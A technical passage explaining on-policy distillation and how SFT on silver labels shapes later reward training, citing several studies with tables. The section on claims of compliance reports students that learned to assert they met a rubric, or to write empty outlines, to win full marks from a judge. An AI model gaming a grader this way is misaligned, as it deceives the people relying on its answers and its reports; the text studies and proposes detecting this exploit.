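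The choice of teacher also matters. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable of four Qwen teachers was the least effective because its distribution was too far from the student's. Li and colleagues add that the teacher's scores become less reliable later in a long answer. This is a problem because the method's main attraction is that the student learns to recover from mistakes in long answers.

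### Combining the teacher with a reward

A student trained only on the teacher's scores learns to match the teacher. Adding a task reward gives it a goal beyond matching the teacher. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues rewarded a student for writing summaries consistent with the article, while a KL term pulled it towards the teacher. Its summaries became more consistent than those of the teacher, which was twelve times its size. They also overlapped more with human summaries than those of a student whose KL term pulled it towards its own starting model.

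The formula for the best policy still applies, with the teacher as the reference model. In the earlier example with three summaries, the exploit's probability rose from 0.05 to 0.42 at β = 1. Suppose the teacher writes the ordinary summary with probability 0.39, the better one with probability 0.60 and the exploit with probability 0.01. Anchoring to the teacher then gives the exploit a probability of 0.09 and the better summary 0.73. The teacher is the safer anchor here only because it writes the exploit less often than the student.

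Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *KDRL*, applied the idea to mathematics. A program checked the final answers, and a 7-billion-parameter teacher scored the tokens of a 1.5-billion-parameter student. The objective was

GRPO objective − β · K2, where K2 = ½ · ( ln( τ / π ) )².

K2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its gradient is correct on average when it is used in the loss. K3, an unbiased estimate whose gradient is biased in the loss, scored 1.4 points lower than K2 on AIME 2024. Summing the log-ratios over each answer and putting the total in the reward made training collapse early. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems after 280 steps.

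| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting student | 51.4% |
| SFT on the teacher's correct answers | 51.5% |
| Reward only (GRPO) | 54.6% |
| Teacher KL only | 56.1% |
| Both, β = 0.002 | 56.8% |
| Both, β falling from 0.005 to 0.001 | 57.2% |
| Teacher | 72.5% |

Combining the signals gained only about one point over using the teacher's scores alone, but it shortened the student's answers by more than 6,000 tokens. Applying the KL term only to wrong answers shortened the combined model's answers by about another 10%, at similar accuracy.

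The advantage of teacher KL over plain reward training depends on whether one compares them at equal steps or equal training time. Teacher KL's steps took longer, and with equal training time the two methods did about equally well. In a second experiment, on a 3-billion-parameter base model, reward training was slightly ahead, at 31.3% to 30.8%, and combining the two reached 32.5%. Xu and colleagues' results therefore don't show the tenfold saving that the Qwen team reported.

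### What the method requires

The teacher must return probabilities for the student's text throughout training, because the student's answers keep changing. In practice, the developer needs a teacher that it owns or that has open weights, and the hardware to run it. Yang and colleagues mention variants that need only the teacher's text.

The simplest version needs one teacher probability per token, or 5,000 numbers for a 5,000-token answer. Comparing full distributions over a 100,000-token vocabulary would take 500 million. The extra numbers are useful because, as Song and Zheng explain, penalising "late" doesn't identify "twice" as the right word, so "twice" gains little if the student gave it little probability. A common compromise is to compare only the most probable tokens. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the student's top 16. Xu and colleagues used the teacher's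 top tokens instead and found training unstable, probably because tokens outside the list were penalised too heavily.

As with soft labels, the two models normally need the same tokenizer. Most of these experiments take the easy solution and use two models from the same family, although *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to models from different families. If the ticket company trained a Qwen student, it would normally use a larger Qwen model as the teacher, even if a commercial model wrote the original silver summaries.

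## How does training on silver labels affect the reward training that follows?

Training on silver labels determines where reward training starts and which answers the policy can find. If the developer uses a KL penalty, the model trained on silver labels is usually also the reference that the penalty pulls the policy back toward. In recent comparisons, students first trained with SFT on a teacher's text ended up worse after reward training than students first trained with on-policy distillation, even when both had scored about the same beforehand. None of these studies varied the KL penalty, so they are better evidence about the effect of the starting point than about the effect of the reference model.

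### Starting point and anchor

Suppose the teacher rarely mentions the customer's deadline. After SFT, only 2% of the student's summaries include it, compared with 20% after another kind of warm start. The judge scores a summary 1 if it includes the deadline and 0 otherwise.

| | Start at 2% | Start at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets where at least one of eight summaries has the deadline | 15% | 83% |
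| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 13% | 65% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

The first row matters with or without the KL penalty. GRPO compares the answers to one prompt, so eight summaries with the same reward don't change the policy. The student that starts at 2% therefore learns nothing about deadlines from most tickets.

The other rows follow from the formula for the best policy, which here multiplies the odds of including the deadline by e^(1/β). With a strong penalty, the omission learned from the teacher largely remains after reward training. With a weaker one, both students should reach the same behavior, though the first may take much longer.

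### MiniELM, a query rewriter

Nguyen, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *RL-based Query Rewriting with Distilled LLM for online E-Commerce Systems*, describe a complete small system with both stages. Their model, MiniELM, rewrites shoppers' queries so that a search engine finds more suitable products. They train it as follows:

1. Find pairs of queries in an Amazon dataset that share several relevant products, and have Llama 3.3 70B check that both queries mean the same thing. This leaves 23,543 silver pairs.
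2. Fine-tune a large model and a small one on these pairs. Without this step, language models wrote rewrites that were too long. Llama 3 8B turned a search for one particular board book into a 14-word description of affectionate books for toddlers.
3. Distil the large model into the small one with a reverse KL loss.
4. Have the small model write two rewrites of a query, run both through the search engine, and score the products. One model rates their relevance, and a formula measures how many are new. A large model plays a shopper with an invented biography and predicts clicks, additions to the cart and purchases.
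5. Update the small model with DPO to prefer the better rewrite.

The printed loss for step 5 leaves out the reference model. For a preferred rewrite a and a rejected rewrite b, it is

L = −ln σ( β · ln( π(a) / π(b) ) ),

while ordinary DPO first divides each probability by the reference model's. Suppose the distilled student writes a nine times as often as b, and the judge prefers each of them half the time. Ordinary DPO would leave the odds at nine to one. The printed loss would move them to one to one, because nothing in it refers to the distilled student.

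Nguyen and colleagues report that reward training improved all the scores from step 4. The policy trained on those same scores, so these gains don't show that it would serve real shoppers better.

### Comparing warm starts after reward training

A warm start that scores well can be a poor basis for reward training. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same reward training to copies of Qwen3-8B that had different starting points. One copy had been through SFT on correct answers by Qwen3-32B, another had been through on-policy distillation from the same teacher with reverse KL, and a third had no preparation. The reward was an exact check of the final answer to a mathematics problem. They repeated the comparison with models that also accept images.

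| | Preparation | Before reward training | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (8 benchmarks) | None | 36.48 | 51.90 | 15.42 |
| | SFT | 37.75 | 47.48 | 9.73 |
| | On-policy distillation | 37.02 | 59.18 | 22.16 |
| Images and text (20 benchmarks) | None | 58.83 | 61.68 | 2.85 |
| | SFT | 52.90 | 61.33 | 8.43 |
| | On-policy distillation | 60.66 | 63.02 | 2.36 |

In the text experiment, SFT gave the highest score before reward training and the lowest after it. Skipping SFT would have been better. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, reward training lowered the SFT student's score from 51.48 to 49.26 and raised the distilled student's from 55.04 to 65.88.

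The differences were much smaller with images. The SFT student lost six points during preparation and recovered them during reward training. It finished ahead of the distilled student on three of the 20 benchmarks, all mathematics competitions.

Dong and colleagues did not compare the resources each preparation required. They also ended each reward run when it showed signs of instability, so the runs may differ in length. The text result is large enough that neither point is likely to explain it, but several runs per method would make it more convincing.

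### Coverage and entropy before reward training

One possible explanation is that SFT leaves the student with fewer correct answers to reinforce. To test this, Dong and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of 1,024 training problems before reward training began. They also measured entropy at words that often introduce a step of reasoning, such as "so", "then" and "however".

| Text student | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 64 | Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers | Entropy at reasoning words (nats) |
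|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 18.4% | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.971 |
| SFT | 29.3% | 77.7% | 55.7% | 0.242 |
| On-policy distillation | 19.3% | 80.0% | 54.4% | 1.048 |

Coverage does not explain the result. The SFT student had slightly more groups with both right and wrong answers, the ones GRPO can learn from. The unprepared and distilled students had almost the same coverage but finished seven points apart.

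Entropy differs much more. An entropy of 1.048 nats is equivalent to an even choice among 2.9 words, and 0.242 nats to one among 1.3, so SFT had greatly narrowed the student's choice of next word.

However, the average overstates how much entropy the SFT student lost. Its entropy was 0.820 in correct answers, not far below the unprepared student's 0.998, but only 0.202 in wrong answers. Longer answers contribute more words to the average, so the low average may come partly from long, repetitive wrong answers. In the models that read images, SFT lowered entropy sharply in correct answers too, from 0.762 to 0.287.

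As one would expect from training on hard labels, SFT also taught the student its teacher's most probable token better than the alternatives. The SFT student's most probable token matched the teacher's 94.25% of the time, compared with 93.82% for the distilled student. But its distribution over the leading tokens was further from the teacher's, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure based on KL) of 0.0172, compared with 0.0147.

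Dong and colleagues suggest that on-policy distillation helps by moving probability towards good continuations while keeping several of them available for reward training to select from. Their measurements fit this account but don't test it, because closeness to the teacher and entropy changed together.

### Forward KL overtakes reverse KL

The best distillation loss can also change when reward training follows. Dong and colleagues distilled the models that read images in four ways, varying the direction of the KL divergence and the source of the text. All four used the teacher's full token probabilities.

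| Text written by | Loss | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse KL | 60.66 | 63.02 |
| Student | Forward KL | 60.17 | 64.87 |
| Teacher | Reverse KL | 57.09 | 61.90 |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 56.12 | 59.20 |

With student-written text, reverse KL scored half a point higher than forward KL before reward training and nearly two points lower after it. Both versions solved 92.68% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, so coverage does not explain this difference either. Entropy at reasoning words was 0.952 with forward KL and 0.629 with reverse KL, which would be consistent with forward KL keeping more of the teacher's alternatives for reward training to narrow down.

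Forward KL on the teacher's text finished last even though it kept the alternatives. It scored below both direct reward training (61.68) and ordinary SFT (61.33), and SFT gave the student no alternatives. The source of the text mattered more than the loss, as in Agarwal and colleagues' earlier experiments on distillation alone.

### Does lost entropy cause the difference?

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, found the same advantage for on-policy distillation in cases where entropy could not explain it. They saved several checkpoints from each kind of preparation and gave each checkpoint the same reward training on mathematics. The ranges below show the final accuracy across checkpoints.

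| Student | After SFT and reward training | After on-policy distillation and reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 33.4–36.8% | 38.5–43.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23.1–25.7% | 26.7–27.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.7–19.6% | 20.1–21.5% |

The 4B comparison is the most informative because the SFT checkpoints started reward training slightly ahead of the distilled ones on average, with overlapping entropy. Some SFT checkpoints had higher entropy than distilled ones and still finished behind them. Runs from SFT had stalled by step 100, while runs from on-policy distillation were still improving at step 260. The two smaller students were already more accurate after on-policy distillation than after SFT, so part of the distilled runs' final lead may come from that head start.

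The two preparations also differed in the amount of text, with SFT using one stored answer per problem and on-policy distillation using four fresh ones. This could matter because, in Hou and colleagues' experiments, SFT caught up with reward training once it had as many answers. Acikgoz and colleagues also cite a study of vision-language models by Shen (2026) in which the higher entropy from on-policy distillation did not improve the final result.

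When distillation stops also affects the result of reward training. The 4B student's accuracy peaked after 50 steps of on-policy distillation and then fell, even as the student kept getting closer to the teacher. Reward training from the step-50 checkpoint ended at 43.1%, compared with 38.5% to 40.8% from later checkpoints.

SFT on silver labels can still be a useful first step. When 75 to 150 steps of SFT preceded on-policy distillation, the student's best accuracy rose from 33.6% to about 35%, and most of the later decline disappeared. More SFT didn't help further. When reward training came before distillation, a student that had reached 38.5% fell to 28.4% after learning from the same teacher.

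### Rubric rewards

The studies so far used exact checks, but Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, used a judging model, which is closer to the ticket company's situation. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the sum of the weights for those criteria divided by the sum of all positive weights.

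One question asks how to relieve neck pain from looking at a phone. Under three of its criteria, an answer gains 9 points for advice on posture, gains 6 for advice to text less, and loses 5 for failing to recommend professional help if symptoms such as numbness develop. If these were the only criteria, an answer that gave both kinds of advice but didn't recommend professional help would score (9 + 6 − 5) / 15 ≈ 0.67.

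Only the teacher was given the rubric. For SFT, it wrote four answers to each question, with instructions to maximise the rubric score. For on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers and was trained with a forward KL loss to match the teacher's token probabilities on them. Qwen3-32B then judged answers during reward training, and GPT-4o-mini graded the final models on new questions.

| Student and benchmark | Reward only | SFT | SFT, then reward | On-policy distillation | On-policy distillation, then reward |
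|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, health | 0.567 | 0.527 | 0.612 | 0.495 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 3B, research questions | 0.667 | 0.540 | 0.743 | 0.594 | 0.776 |
| Qwen 3B, science | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.682 | 0.642 | 0.735 |
| Qwen 7B, health | 0.583 | 0.513 | 0.607 | 0.582 | 0.673 |
| Qwen 7B, research questions | 0.672 | 0.598 | 0.721 | 0.614 | 0.797 |
| Qwen 7B, science | 0.651 | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.705 | 0.829 |
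| Llama 8B, health | 0.602 | 0.471 | 0.526 | 0.501 | 0.634 |

On-policy distillation followed by reward training scored highest in every row, beating SFT by 0.014 to 0.108. SFT was usually better than no preparation, unlike in Dong and colleagues' text experiment, but it was worse for Llama. SFT may have helped here because its answers contained information from the rubric that the student could not otherwise see.

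Two further experiments by Wang and colleagues test possible reasons for SFT's disadvantage. In the first, they raised the teacher's sampling temperature to make the SFT answers more varied. The student's entropy rose, though not to the level of on-policy distillation. After 200 steps of reward training, its average reward was 0.709, compared with 0.711 for ordinary SFT and 0.776 for on-policy distillation. This is stronger evidence against a simple entropy explanation than the overlap between checkpoints, because Wang and colleagues changed the entropy deliberately.

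In the second, the teacher wrote eight answers to each health question, and Wang and colleagues kept either the four that the judge scored highest or the four it scored lowest. The higher-scoring answers gave the student a small initial advantage. After 300 steps of reward training, the two versions of the student had similar average scores over three runs. A developer who plans a long reward stage may therefore gain little from selecting silver answers by a judge's score, at least when the reward comes from the same judge.

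### Claims of compliance

SFT can also teach a student the beginnings of an exploit. On the science questions, students that began with SFT increasingly wrote that they had met the rubric instead of answering. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, the SFT student wrote that its answer was thousands of words long, included the full derivation and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. The student that began with on-policy distillation wrote out actual formulas and received 0.648.

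Wang and colleagues searched for such claims with a list of keywords and phrases. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore unsupported claims and quote evidence for each criterion.

| After 600 steps of reward training | SFT start | On-policy distillation start |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

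The exploit also weakened the training signal. In 41.2% of the groups from the SFT start, all eight answers received full marks, so the rubric score no longer separated good answers from empty ones.

These figures are for answers to training questions late in a run. The SFT models in the earlier table scored much higher on new science questions, 0.682 and 0.815, even though GPT-4o-mini had similar instructions to disregard claims. Those models may come from runs or checkpoints with less of this behaviour, or GPT-4o-mini may have graded more leniently.

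The claims of quality probably came from the teacher's instructions. The teacher was told to maximise its score, so it may have added these claims to otherwise good answers. The student learned to give good answers and to make the claims, and reward training then favoured the claims because they were easier to produce. The habit didn't transfer under on-policy distillation, possibly because the student never had to reproduce a complete answer by the teacher.

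Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. In another run, the teacher's only instruction was to write a complete answer. The student then learned to write outlines, with instructions such as "provide a quantitative example" but no example. A rule that detects lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of its answers after 896 steps, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Some outlines are legitimate advice, so the flagged share only approximates the share of exploits, but the drop in score shows that many were empty.

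### How much SFT?

In *SPEAR*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT on DeepSeek-V3.2's answers to part of a set of mathematics problems, then used the remaining problems for reward training. Accuracy was highest when 30% of the problems went to SFT. It was lower with no SFT and declined steadily as the share rose above 30%.

SFT may not have caused the decline. The two stages drew on the same set of problems, so the model that used 90% of them for SFT had few left for reward training. The experiment also covers just one model and one dataset. It is reasonable evidence that some SFT helps, but 30% may not be the best share in other settings.

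The content of silver labels may matter more than their number. In Zeng, Cheng and colleagues' *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a large Gemma model reviewed each step that a small customer-service agent took. For each mistake, it wrote a critique and a corrected action, and the agent trained on both, with the mistake left in its context. The usual alternative is to train on the large model's own successful conversations.

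Zeng and colleagues compared these two warm starts with each other and with no warm start over 300 steps of reward training on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The critique-trained model finished about 5% above both others on new tasks. The model trained on the large model's conversations earned more reward during training than the model with no warm start, but did no better on new tasks. They suspect that it had learned patterns specific to the training tasks, which reward training then reinforced.

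The critique-trained model was already ahead before reward training began, with a success rate of 60.3% against 53.3% and 47.8%, and reward training preserved part of that lead. This was a single comparison with one model, but it fits the other results in that critique training and on-policy distillation both use situations that the student's own actions led to.

### Did the KL penalty matter?

The studies differ in whether they anchor the policy at all.

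| Study | Source of the reward | KL penalty in the reward stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Relevance, new products, simulated shoppers | None in the printed loss |
| Dong and colleagues, text | Exact check | Not stated |
| Dong and colleagues, images and text | Exact check | 0.01 |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Exact check | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Judge with a rubric | 0.001 (listed for the 3B student) |
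| Li and colleagues | Exact check and similarity to the teacher's steps | 0.04 in the settings, but no KL term in the printed objective |
| Zeng and colleagues | Database check and a judge | 0.001 |

The disadvantage of SFT can arise without any anchor, as Acikgoz and colleagues found. We can't tell from the studies with a penalty how much the anchor adds, because they used the same penalty for every warm start. If each run was anchored to its starting checkpoint, as is usual, changing the warm start also changed the anchor. Separating the two effects would take four runs, one for each combination of starting checkpoint (SFT or distilled) and anchor (SFT or distilled).

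The rubric experiment shows that a very small KL penalty can fail to stop an exploit, and the formula for the best policy shows why. In the physics example, the empty answer scored about 0.35 higher than the real one. With β = 0.001, that difference multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the empty answer rather than the real one by e³⁵², so the penalty has practically no effect. The actual training differs from the formula in details such as how it scales rewards, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

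With β = 0.1, the same lead multiplies the odds by about 34, so the result depends heavily on the warm start. If empty claims make up 10% of answers after SFT, their share rises to 79% at the optimum, compared with about 3% if they start at 0.1%. Anchoring to an SFT checkpoint is therefore much safer if the developer first removes such claims from the silver answers, and a keyword search like Wang and colleagues' is an easy way to find them.

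### When one model writes the labels and gives the rewards

A developer may use the same large model as teacher and judge because it is already set up for the task. The judge may then reward the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher summarizes disputed card payments as ordinary refund requests. After SFT, the student makes the same mistake on 90% of such tickets and gets the other 10% right. The judge then gives the wrong summaries a reward of 1 and the correct ones 0.

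| Anchor | Correct summaries under the anchor | Optimum, β = 2 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 10% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Model before SFT | 40% | 29% | 8% |

A KL penalty towards the SFT checkpoint cannot raise the share of correct summaries above 10%, however strong it is. Strengthening it only slows the loss of correct summaries.

Anchoring to a model can correct a shared error only if that model makes the error less often. In the second row, the model from before SFT gets 40% right, so a strong enough KL penalty for moving away from it would undo part of the error the student learned from the teacher, but also much of what the student learned correctly.

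In practice, an outside check on correctness does more than the KL anchor to keep the student from copying the large model's mistakes. Li and colleagues reward the student partly for reasoning like DeepSeek. A program extracts the main steps from the student's answer and from DeepSeek's, and measures how many appear in both in the same order. An answer earns 1 point for a correct result and up to 0.5 for similar steps. A wrong answer therefore earns at most 0.5, even if it matches DeepSeek's steps exactly, which is less than any correct answer earns.

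When Li and colleagues removed the point for correctness and rewarded the student only for resembling its teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 25.4% on mathematics, compared with 30.6% under the full reward. This was slightly below the 26.8% it had scored before any training.

Zeng and colleagues also used the same Gemma model to write the critiques, play the customer, and judge whether the agent had told the customer what was required. The main check compared the final state of a database with the correct state, which limits how much a biased judge could affect the results. But the model was also a judge in the final test, so the results would not have revealed any kind of error it missed both when critiquing and when judging.

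A model can sometimes correct its own errors if the judge has information that the teacher lacked. Zeng and colleagues tested this by having the large Gemma model critique its own attempts while seeing the correct actions. Training on these critiques raised its success rate from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% on online shopping. Critiques written without the correct actions were less useful for the smaller students, whose average success fell by 7.5%.

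Better instructions can help too. Wang and colleagues' judge gave full marks to empty claims, but rejected most of them once it had to quote evidence. The original error came partly from how the developers asked the question, so they could have prevented some of the exploitation without a different model or a stronger penalty.

Before it starts reward training, the ticket company can look for shared errors using gold summaries that it doesn't need for the final test. On tickets where the teacher made a mistake, it can show the judge both the teacher's summary and the support agents' summary, without saying which is which. If the judge often picks the teacher's summary, adjusting β would not fix the problem, so the company should change the judge's instructions, give it more information or choose another judge.
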